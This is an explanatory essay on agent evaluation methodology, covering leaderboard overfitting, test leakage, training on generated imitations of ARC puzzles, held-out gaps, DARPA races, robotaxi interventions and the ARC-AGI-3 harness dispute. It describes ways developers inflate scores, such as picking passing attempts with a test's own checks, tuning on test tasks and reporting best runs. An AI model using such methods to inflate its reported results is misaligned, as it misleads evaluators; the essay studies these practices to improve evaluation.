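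Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) for *k* entries and *n* hidden data points. Organisers on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, published ordinary scores and relied mainly on limiting how often teams could submit. The possible error in those scores grows with √*k*. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. When Blum and Hardt attacked both mechanisms with entries designed to exploit the feedback, Kaggle's scores quickly became less accurate, while the Ladder's were only slightly off. On the real entries from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

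This guarantee does little for a typical agent test. With 100 entries and 100 tasks, (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) is already 0.36, or 36 points, before multiplying by the constant in the proof. A million hidden examples would bring it under 2 points, but agent tests usually have a few hundred tasks. A team can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. As an alternative, Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

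When nobody is attacking a test, repeated use may cause little overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues looked at over a hundred Kaggle contests in which teams had repeatedly checked their progress against a public ranking, while a separate set of data, used only once, decided the winner. Teams that had fitted their entries to the public ranking should have done noticeably worse in the final one. The researchers found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", which somewhat surprised them.

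The result is reassuring about ordinary reuse, but it may not apply to agents. Kaggle contestants were judged on the final data, so they had more reason to distrust a lucky public score than a company that advertises its place on a leaderboard. They also submitted lists of predictions, which an organiser can check against far more examples than anyone could turn into agent tasks.

Developers have automated the tuning of agents through *harness evolution*, in which a language model reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites the harness, runs the tasks again and repeats. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier studies had tuned and scored harnesses on the same tasks. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 held-out.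 Averaged over three models, the tuned harnesses and the original harness both passed 63.2 percent of the held-out tasks. When all 89 tasks served for both tuning and scoring, the average for a single attempt had risen from 67.6 to 69.7 percent.

Wang and colleagues concluded that harness evolution seems prone to severe overfitting. A two-point difference is weak evidence that the overfitting is severe, since one run of 34 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Another of their results shows the effect of access to the scoring more clearly. They kept the original harness unchanged, let the agent attempt each task five times and used the test's own checks to select a successful attempt. The score rose from 67.6 to 82.0 percent, although the agent had not improved.

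### Leakage

Repeated scoring gives information away slowly, but leakage can reveal a task and its answer at once. Some of this risk is unavoidable because many models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the tasks there. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of withheld task used by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests. The Foundation has sent the *semi-private* tasks to commercial models, but not the *private* ones.

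Published results can also leak the answers to withheld tasks. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) releases only overall totals for its held-out tasks, because an agent's solution to a task, or the grader's comments on it, would disclose the answer.

SWE-bench Verified shows what happens to a test whose contents are fully public. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent must fix a problem in real software. Hidden errors in such a test are easy to confuse with contamination. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and said that the test had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's report on the audit, OpenAI found two separate problems.

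The test had two problems. Some of its tasks had appeared in the training data of leading models, and some of its grading was faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that it had selected because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full set of 500. The share is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, which were not selected for repeated failure.

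Contamination raises the score of a model that has seen the answers, while a faulty test lowers the score of an agent that solved the problem in its own way. These effects do not cancel out, because models differ in what they have seen. They may even reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original programmer's version of a repair, a model that remembers that version has an advantage over one that works out an equally good repair. New tasks would deal with contamination but could contain just as many faulty tests, while correcting the existing tests would leave the contamination in place.

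### Training on imitations

A developer who has never seen a hidden task may still be able to practise on thousands like it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 of 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 of 2025. Each puzzle in these tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People wrote each puzzle by hand with its own rule, and the foundation took official scores only from withheld puzzles, so memorising the public ones should have been of little use.

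The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could get round this. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because a completed grid is either right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions and repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, nearly every hidden one will be similar to some practice puzzle. The model can then solve the hidden puzzles with little of the ability to deal with novelty that the test was meant to measure.

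As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code ARC puzzles use.

That is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that anybody generated imitations or that they raised the model's score. The public puzzles had been online for years, and the model could have picked up the colour code from web pages about them. Chollet and colleagues, who include the founders of ARC Prize, acknowledged that they could not tell whether the effect was accidental or intentional, or how large it was.

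The foundation's 2025 contest offers better evidence that the method can work. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on generated puzzles and solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the second-place team solved 16.5 percent. NVARC also trained its model further on each puzzle during the test and built on the previous year's winning entry, so the margin does not measure the effect of the generated puzzles alone.

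ARC's designers intended its puzzles as a sample of unfamiliar problems in general. A model that has practised on a million similar grids may do well on any ARC puzzle without improving at anything else. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on whether the test is meant to measure skill at unfamiliar problems or only at ARC puzzles. The model would score equally well on public and hidden puzzles, so comparing the two scores could not reveal the problem.

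For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a prize competition. That is more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation also made the hidden games differ in kind from the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanisms, have limited overlap with the public set, and are considerably harder.

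To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The foundation never lists scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying moves recorded from human players. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports an agent that completed every public level without replaying recorded moves. Rodionov claims only that the agent has exhausted the public set, because the model it used came out after the games did and he had not tested the agent on hidden games.

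Making the hidden games different makes them harder to imitate, but not impossible. A developer could still generate thousands of varied games in the same format, which the foundation calls a form of overfitting that it wants to discount. The foundation can refuse to rank a harness built for the games, but it cannot inspect everything a company used to train a model.

### Measuring the held-out gap

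The gap between an agent's scores on public and held-out tasks measures overfitting only if the two sets are equally difficult. The simplest way to achieve this is to write all the tasks first and then divide them at random. The evaluator should also run the agent on both sets with the same harness, model version and time limit, because a difference in any of these could produce a gap by itself.

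Small sets make the gap very uncertain. For two sets of *n* tasks each and a pass rate near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 / *n*). With 100 tasks in each set, this is 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. For a true gap of 5 points to be twice the standard error, each set needs about 800 tasks. Repeating the runs reduces the chance variation within tasks, but not the variation from which tasks ended up in which set.

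If the public and hidden sets differ in difficulty, a reference agent can be used to correct for the difference, much as DARPA's baseline program was for its changing courses. Suppose an agent whose developers had no access to either set scores 60 on the public tasks and 50 on the hidden ones, while a new agent scores 80 and 60. Of the new agent's 20-point gap, about 10 points probably reflect harder tasks and the other 10 may reflect overfitting. The correction assumes that the harder tasks lower both agents' scores by about the same number of points, which becomes doubtful when one agent scores close to 0 or 100.

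ARC-AGI-3 shows that the two purposes of a hidden set, testing whether an agent can cope with novelty and measuring overfitting, can conflict. Its hidden games are a better test of novelty because they are designed to be harder than the public games and different from them. But even an agent that had never seen the public games would probably do worse on the hidden ones, so the difference between public and hidden scores cannot isolate overfitting.

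Trashchenkov's power-systems test comes closer to a matched comparison. It covers 41 types of problem in electrical engineering, such as calculating the current in a short circuit or scheduling generators. Each type has one public case, and a program makes held-out cases by changing the numbers in it. A secret value, the *seed*, determines the program's random choices. In June 2026, Trashchenkov ran three agents on the public cases and on one new case of each type.

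| Agent | Mean public score | Mean held-out score | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.973 | 0.995 | −0.022 |
| Cursor (Composer 2.5) | 0.973 | 1.000 | −0.027 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The gaps are slightly negative, so there is no sign that the agents had memorised the public cases. Trashchenkov suggests that the new cases happened to be slightly easier. The difference for Codex is less than one task in 41, and each agent ran only once. The scores are also so close to the maximum that a small advantage from memorised answers would not be detectable.

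As with CoinRun's levels, even a precisely measured gap of zero would be evidence only that the agent had not memorised answers. It would be little evidence of whether the agent could handle a type of problem beyond the existing 41. Trashchenkov presents the generator mainly as a precaution, since it can supply fresh cases after models have trained on the public ones.

In 2005, DARPA compared teams' results on the qualifying course, which they knew in advance, with their results on the race route, which they did not. It reported that the two were "highly correlated", with the top teams in one doing well in the other, and took this as confirmation that its method of choosing finalists was valid.

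A correlation shows that the two tests rank vehicles similarly, but the vehicles may still have performed much worse in one than in the other. If every vehicle had been half as reliable on the secret route as on the known course, the correlation could still have been perfect. DARPA also found that race results correlated with its ratings of videos the teams submitted months earlier. The teams evidently differed so much in general ability that almost any sensible assessment would have put many of them in the right order.

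There were exceptions, which show why the secret route was still worth running. Mojavaton completed the qualifying course on its first attempt but covered only 23 of the race's 132 miles. The comparison also leaves out the 20 vehicles that DARPA eliminated after the qualifying event, because they never drove the secret route.

### The dispute over secret tests

Keeping a test secret prevents the most direct form of contamination, in which a model learns the test and its answers from the web. In an announcement for a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, some researchers argue for tests that organisers never release, run under controlled conditions and continually renew. They claim this would make contamination "impossible by design". That is too strong, because the hidden tasks still have to reach the model somehow, and a model can be trained on imitations of them without any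 leak.

The objection is that outsiders cannot check a secret test, so they have to trust the evaluator that the tasks are fair, the grading is correct and no developer received special access. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, takes this side in *Community Evals* (2026), complaining in the subtitle about "black-box leaderboards". It announced a system in which anyone can submit scores and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. Reproducibility does not solve contamination, however, because everyone who repeats a public test on a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score.

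A withheld test needs outside checks because developers cannot inspect it for faults themselves. OpenAI could examine the tests in SWE-bench Verified because they were public, and it found dozens that rejected correct work. Similar faults in a withheld test might remain for years, leaving developers unable to find out why their agents failed.

Trashchenkov found an error in his own grader. In a held-out case about locating a fault in a power network, all three agents named the same section, which fitted the instrument readings and the customers' complaints. The grader marked them wrong because a programming error had shifted its model of the network by one position. His automatic checks missed the error because the program that supplied the reference answers shared the faulty code. If every agent fails a task in the same way, he recommends treating the task as suspect until somebody has inspected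 it. He notes that this works only while agents are good enough that they seldom all fail through their own mistakes.

Private checks can catch some faults too. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each candidate game and used only the games that at least two people had completed, which guards against unsolvable games. Outsiders still have to trust the foundation's account of the results.

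One compromise is to publish the method and withhold only the particular tasks. Anyone can read Trashchenkov's generator and grader, but without the seed they cannot tell which numbers will appear. This works well against grading errors and memorised answers, but it also lets developers generate the practice tasks they need to train on imitations of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation took the opposite risk by hiding its games. Outsiders know less about them, which makes them harder both to imitate and to check.

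What to withhold depends on the purpose of the test. If the agent's job consists of the 41 types of calculation, practising on the generator's output is useful preparation, so there is little reason to hide it. If the test is meant to show how an agent deals with something new, the evaluator has to withhold the types of task as well.

In either case, an evaluator can release the tasks, the answers and the agents' solutions after a round, so that outsiders can find mistakes and correct the scores. DARPA did something similar when it gave its LittleDog teams the obstacle boards it had already used in a test. Released tasks are no longer withheld, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next round. A generator can produce them from another seed, but replacing the hand-made games of ARC-AGI-3, which took a dedicated studio to make, would mean building and testing dozens of new ones.

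## What counts as human help, and how is it kept out?

Every agent depends on people to choose its sensors, write its software or train its model, so a ban on human help has to specify which help it forbids. People can help by building knowledge of the test into the agent, preparing it after they have seen the task, intervening during the run, or choosing afterwards which run to report.

| When the help enters | Vehicle | Software agent | Usual safeguard |
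|---|---|---|---|
| While building the agent | Storing a recorded drive | Writing strategies for a known test into the harness | Withhold the conditions |
| Between the reveal and the start | Editing the route file | Writing instructions for the particular task | Shorten or remove the interval |
| During the run | Steering by radio | Answering the agent's question | The evaluator starts the run and keeps the team out |
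| After the run | Reporting the best of several drives | Reporting the best of several settings | Name the run that counts beforehand |

### Preparing for a known route

In 2005, DARPA gave the teams the route two hours before the start of its desert race. Staff at Carnegie Mellon University, which had entered two trucks, used that time to compare the route with maps and aerial images, then adjusted the path and the planned speeds by hand. During the race, the trucks used their sensors to keep to the road and avoid obstacles. Stanford mostly left the preparation to software that smoothed the route. Carnegie Mellon's faster truck finished about eleven minutes behind Stanford's Stanley.

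The editors worked on the actual course, so the trucks' times measured the vehicles and the editors together. Measuring them together is reasonable if an army would also have staff to plan a convoy's route, but less so if the vehicle must set off within minutes for a new destination. The race results can't show how much the editing helped, because each truck drove the course only once.

An evaluator can prevent this kind of help by ensuring that the team never knows the tasks while it can still change the program. The ARC Prize Foundation does this when it verifies an outside team's program on its hidden reasoning tasks. Under its testing policy, the team submits a notebook, a file of code that runs online. Staff check the code, replace the public tasks with hidden ones and start the run, which must finish within 12 hours. They may reject an entry that needs manual work to start.

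### Stops, supervisors and remote helpers

Evaluators do not usually count a safety stop as assistance, even though a person triggers it during the run. It halts the vehicle without directing it anywhere, so it does not bring a vehicle that cannot drive itself any closer to the finish. The exception is a stop that saves the vehicle from its own bad driving. DARPA's draft rules of 2003 disqualified a team whose vehicle needed such a stop.

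DARPA allowed more help in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. Teams sent groups of robots into tunnels, caves and underground city structures to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins. During a run, one human supervisor per team could see the robots' data and send them commands. The other team members could prepare the robots at the entrance but not help direct the search.

Each team had one supervisor for several robots, so it could not win by driving each of them by remote control. Rock and long passages also blocked radio signals, so a robot that went deep enough had to explore alone and bring its findings back into range. Having only one supervisor limited human help without banning it, which suited the purpose, since a rescue team would want to direct its robots but could not spare a driver for each one. The score still measured the robots and their supervisor together,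 so a skilled supervisor could raise it.

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads have often measured human help by the distance driven per intervention. California has required those testing there to report their mileage and *disengagements* every year. A disengagement occurs when the vehicle leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed or because the test driver must take over immediately for safety.

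The 2019 reports show why these figures are hard to compare. Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,200. Six events are too few to establish that Baidu was ahead. If disengagements occur independently, Baidu's count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 8,000 miles and one per 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's figure.

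Even with more data, the companies' figures would not have been comparable. Each company chose its own roads, and a test driver has fewer reasons to take over on a mile of empty highway than on a mile of city traffic. Each company also judged which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Test drivers could improve their company's figure by waiting longer before taking over, but that made the test more dangerous. The reports covered only testing, so they left out paid rides by companies permitted to run a commercial service.

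Remote assistance makes the count even less informative. When a driverless robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a question and camera views to a person in an office, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around. The answer is an intervention because it changes what the car does or lets it continue, but it is not a disengagement because nobody takes the wheel.

Waymo executives told US senators in February 2026 that the company's remote assistants, some of them in the Philippines, guide the cars but do not drive them. A "driverless" car in this sense has nobody in the driver's seat and nobody steering remotely, but it still relies on people for help. Tesla used the term "robotaxi" even more loosely when it launched its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

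When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests delayed some answers and added to congestion. The average distance between requests would not have revealed such delays, so an evaluator would also need to know how long the cars wait for an answer and what they do in the meantime.

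### What a harness may contain

Nobody helps the agent during a run of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the dispute over human help is about the harness. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline for a level gets a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more, so a score of 60 percent does not mean that the agent won 60 percent of the games.

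When the test launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard allowed no specially built harness. Every model received the same short instructions to play and win, and on each turn it could use what it had written in its previous reply. *ARC-AGI-3* compares this to a person arriving at the testing centre without having heard of the games. The foundation wanted to measure the model, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for its test.

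The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games to find out how much a harness could raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 0 percent on a variant of the public game TR87 without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. Its official score on the hidden semi-private games was 0.50 percent.

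According to the foundation, the researchers built their harnesses around the games ls20, ft09 and vc33, when they did not yet have access to the rest of the public set. TR87 was therefore apparently as new to them as BP35. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* nevertheless described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar, and the foundation concluded that the benefit of such harnesses does not carry over from games their designers have seen to games they have not. The result is better evidence that a harness can work on one new game and not another than that it works only on games its designers knew.

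Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, because it could not otherwise have scored 97.1 percent on any of them. The harness supplied what the model lacked in TR87, which was either a workable strategy or a way to keep track of one.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which is separate from the official one, lists two entries by the foundation itself. One, a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human knowledge built in as possible, scored 95.3 percent on the public games. The other, a general-purpose agent harness called OpenClaw, which the foundation adapted to the games and gave memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2 percent. The leaderboard does not name the model behind either entry, so the difference may not be due to the harness alone. Several outside teams have reported scores of 99 percent or more on the public games, but the foundation has not verified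 them.

The boundary between a model and its harness also moves over time, so a technique that counts as outside help now may later count as the model's own ability. The foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers first added this to an existing model from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects other general ideas from harnesses to move into models too.

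### OpenAI's case against the official harness

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, although OpenAI credited it with solving open problems in mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness was a source of error because two of its features made the model forget.

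The model reasoned privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning once the move was made. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 42 game screens at one character for each of a screen's 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. The model then lost anything it had learned in those messages unless it had kept repeating it in its notes.

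OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and *compaction* replaces old history with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 percent. This is compatible with the foundation's statement that people can solve all the games, which means that at least two testers completed each one.

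OpenAI ran these tests itself, on public games, and had an interest in the result. The rise from 13.3 to 38.3 percent is still a fair comparison, because both scores came from the same model on the same games. But it does not show that Sol outperforms Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent a few days earlier on the semi-private games and under the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the two scores side by side. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of *reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

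Nobody can confidently convert a public score into a semi-private one, because the foundation has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier. The testing policy describes them as harder and says teams should expect higher scores on the semi-private set. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on public games and 7.8 percent on semi-private ones, which fits the paper's account better than the policy's.

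The Decoder reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded with a rule for permitted settings. A harness may not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General-purpose settings are acceptable if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer who uses the model through its API. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

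The rule separates the two cases fairly well. A harness with instructions for approaching the games gives the model part of the solution, while compaction gives it no information about the games. The distinction is less clear when a developer chooses which settings to use. OpenAI did not design its two settings for ARC-AGI-3, but it chose to use them there after studying its model's failed attempts. A company could likewise pick the combination of general settings that scores best on the public games, and so overfit without breaking the rule.

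### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives separate results for the *Standard harness*, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses, and the *Provider Adapter harness*, which uses retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below are all for semi-private games, and costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

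| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Extra reasoning helped a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter with the effort set to none. This pattern fits OpenAI's explanation. More effort helps a model that loses its plan after every move and has to reconstruct it, but a model that keeps its plan has less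 to reconstruct. The foundation also found that, in the cases Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens, the small units of text in which providers measure a model's work.

The evidence is stronger than OpenAI's July experiment because the foundation ran both tests itself, on hidden games. It confirms that the official harness had concealed much of what such a model can do. The Standard harness may still be useful, since OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends different harnesses for different claims. An evaluator testing whether one system outperforms another should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness, or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator testing what a system is capable of should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably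 choose.

By that standard, Astra's 62.7 percent is the score to compare with other models' scores under the Standard harness, such as Sol's 7.8 percent. Opus 5 ran only at high effort, so its 30.2 percent is best compared with Astra's 54.8 percent. The 99.9 percent is evidence of what Astra can do when it keeps its reasoning, as it does in OpenAI's products. Constantin found that many people had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

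The Standard harness can also affect models unequally, even when the rules are the same for all of them. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it penalises them more than a model trained to write everything important in its notes. The Decoder noted a dispute over whether the foundation had used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude.

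The foundation now reports both results and labels the harness each time. This seems right, since the two results measure different things. Such effects are also common beyond ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the software around a model greatly affects agents' test results, especially for weaker models.

### Choosing which run to report

A developer can also help an agent after the run by choosing which result to publish. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI described the scores as "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). This choice hardly mattered under the Provider Adapter, where the results in the table lie between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, but the scores at medium and maximum effort differed by 24 points under the Standard harness.

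The score rises steadily with effort, so that difference is not just luck. A user who can select maximum effort can expect to benefit from it, so reporting the best setting is legitimate if the announcement names it. The reader is misled if the best setting varies from test to test, because one row of a table might then show a slow and expensive configuration and the next a quick one, and no single configuration would achieve all the scores. Fortune noted that OpenAI openly said it had measured its figures under the best possible conditions, which might differ slightly from those in the ordinary ChatGPT product.

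Repeating a run and keeping the best result has no such justification, because the gain comes from luck. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, which leaves no repeats to choose from but makes each score noisier. Astra's high setting scored one point above its maximum setting, and that difference may be due to chance alone. ARC Prize also commits to saying when and why it omits a reasoning level, so that it cannot leave out a bad result without explanation.

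Results can also change after publication. Constantin reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics for Astra after the launch. A correction may be sound, for example if the original run had a technical fault. But a developer who reruns only the tests with disappointing results will correct mistakes that lowered a score and miss those that raised one. An evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding in advance what justifies a rerun and applying the same criteria to good and bad scores.

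Races leave teams less room to hide failed runs, because everyone sees the one official run. But Carnegie Mellon still had two chances in 2005 because it entered two trucks, one set to drive faster than the other. If each truck independently had a 50 percent chance of finishing, at least one would finish 75 percent of the time. A reader who looked only at the university's best result would therefore overestimate how reliable each truck was.

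### Is unaided performance the right thing to measure?

One may object that a test without human help measures the wrong thing, because most agents in use today work with people who can help them. A programmer who uses an agent to repair software can answer its questions, notice when it has misunderstood, and stop it. If a two-minute answer saves four hours of work, forbidding that answer makes the agent look far less useful than it is.

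A ban on human help can reward bad judgement. Suppose an instruction has two plausible readings and the agent cannot tell which the user meant. An agent that guesses will pass about half the time, while one that stops to ask will always fail because nobody is allowed to reply. A developer who wants a high score will therefore train the agent to guess, even though an agent that asks may be better to work with.

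The reason to test agents without help is that they may have to work when nobody is available or paying attention. People run agents overnight, and one person may supervise many at once. If each agent needs three minutes of attention per hour, a supervisor can look after 20 at most, and fewer in practice because their requests will sometimes coincide, as those from Waymo's cars did during the power cut. An agent that does well only with help also requires the person to notice when it is going wrong. If an expert watches every step of a test, the test won't measure how much damage the agent does when unsupervised.

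Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that, according to OpenAI's own figures from September 2026, over half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If agents completed 80 of 100 such tasks with people available to help, fewer than 40 of those successes would have come without help. The lower number would be the better guide for a laboratory that wanted to leave the agents alone, while one with researchers at hand could rely on the 80.

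The figure is a limited measure of autonomy because it covers only successful tasks, leaving out those where people intervened and the agent still failed. It also depends on what "needed" means. A person who corrects an agent after ten minutes cannot know whether it would have detected the mistake itself after twenty. To find out, an evaluator would have to run similar tasks without help and compare the results.

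An evaluator with the resources for both should therefore test the agent alone and then with a helper whose role is fixed in advance. The rules could let the helper answer questions but not volunteer advice, and could limit the total time. The evaluator would record each intervention and how long it took, and report both with the assisted score. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks with five minutes of help per task is a different product from one that needs an hour per task to reach the same score.

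## What does a reward fixed in advance measure?

Fixing any reward in advance stops an evaluator from changing the goal after seeing the results, but how much can be learned about the agents from those results depends on the reward's form. A prize for crossing a threshold, a pass mark that any number of entrants may meet, and a continuous score each leave out different information.

### A prize for crossing a threshold

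Under a threshold prize such as DARPA's $2 million for the desert race, an agent that narrowly misses the goal earns the same as one that never leaves the start. Nobody can argue afterwards that a near miss deserves the money. But if a single failure ends the run, luck strongly influences who wins.

If a vehicle has a 0.5 percent chance of failing on each mile, its chance of finishing a 132-mile course is 0.995¹³², or about 52 percent. With a 1 percent chance of failing per mile, that falls to 0.99¹³², or about 27 percent.

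When two such vehicles drive the course once each, the more reliable one is the only finisher 38 percent of the time, and the less reliable one is the only finisher 13 percent of the time. The other 49 percent of the time, both finish or neither does, so the result does not distinguish between them. Each vehicle would have to drive the course about 28 times before the expected difference between their finishing rates was twice its standard error.

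Organisers who also record distance can break most of the ties. The more reliable vehicle goes farther 58 percent of the time and the less reliable one 29 percent, so one run each is still weak evidence.

Distance is most useful when the course is far too hard for everyone. If the two vehicles had a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of failing per mile, even the better one would finish only about once in 900 attempts. Organisers who recorded only finishes would almost certainly be unable to tell the two apart. But the better vehicle would average about 19 miles and the other about 9, and the better one would go further about two thirds of the time.

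In the 2005 desert race, 17 of the 18 vehicles that failed to finish went further than the best vehicle of 2004, an improvement that a list of finishers would leave out. Measuring progress by distance assumes that every mile is equally dangerous, which is not true of any real course. A vehicle that stopped at mile 20 may have met the worst stretch of the route, so distances are comparable only between vehicles on the same course.

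The ARC Prize Foundation's annual contests also set a threshold for their grand prize, which in 2024 and 2025 was a score of 85 percent on private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* records that nobody claimed the prize in either year. The best entry scored 53.5 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025. The 2025 contest used the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so the lower score does not mean that the entrants got worse. Someone who knew only that the prize went unclaimed would miss both the progress in 2024 and the harder puzzles in 2025.

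Luck matters less in this contest than in a race, because the private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains 120 puzzles. If an entry has an 80 percent chance of solving each puzzle, independently of the others, it reaches the 85 percent threshold about 10 times in 100. An entry with a 90 percent chance reaches it about 97 times in 100.

An unclaimed prize may show only that nobody did the task under the contest's conditions, not that AI cannot do it. Contest programs run without internet access, which excludes models available only through their developers' servers. The winning entry of 2025 cost about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also verified a system outside the contest, a harness that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder described both earlier tests as effectively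 saturated.

For 2026, the foundation kept the ARC-AGI-2 contest open and added one for ARC-AGI-3. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the first eligible agent to score 100 percent wins $700,000, and the prize carries over to the next annual contest if nobody does. ARC Prize will accept 2026 entries until 2 November and plans to announce the results on 4 December. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report a provisional score of 31.53 percent for their own entry, which combines a new program with the 2025 winner's. That is above last year's best but far below 85 percent.

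A threshold of 100 percent has the same problem as the desert race. The total is an average over 55 private games, each capped at 100 percent, so an agent must get full marks on every game to win. An agent with a 99 percent chance of full marks on each game would win only about 58 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private games, which would have missed the threshold even if internet access were allowed.

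The foundation also guarantees $75,000 to the five best entries, whatever they score. Prizes for rank give teams a reason to enter even when they can't reach the threshold, but winning one shows only that a team beat the other entrants. In 2025, for example, the fourth-placed team received $5,000 for a score of 6.67 percent.

### A pass mark that everyone may meet

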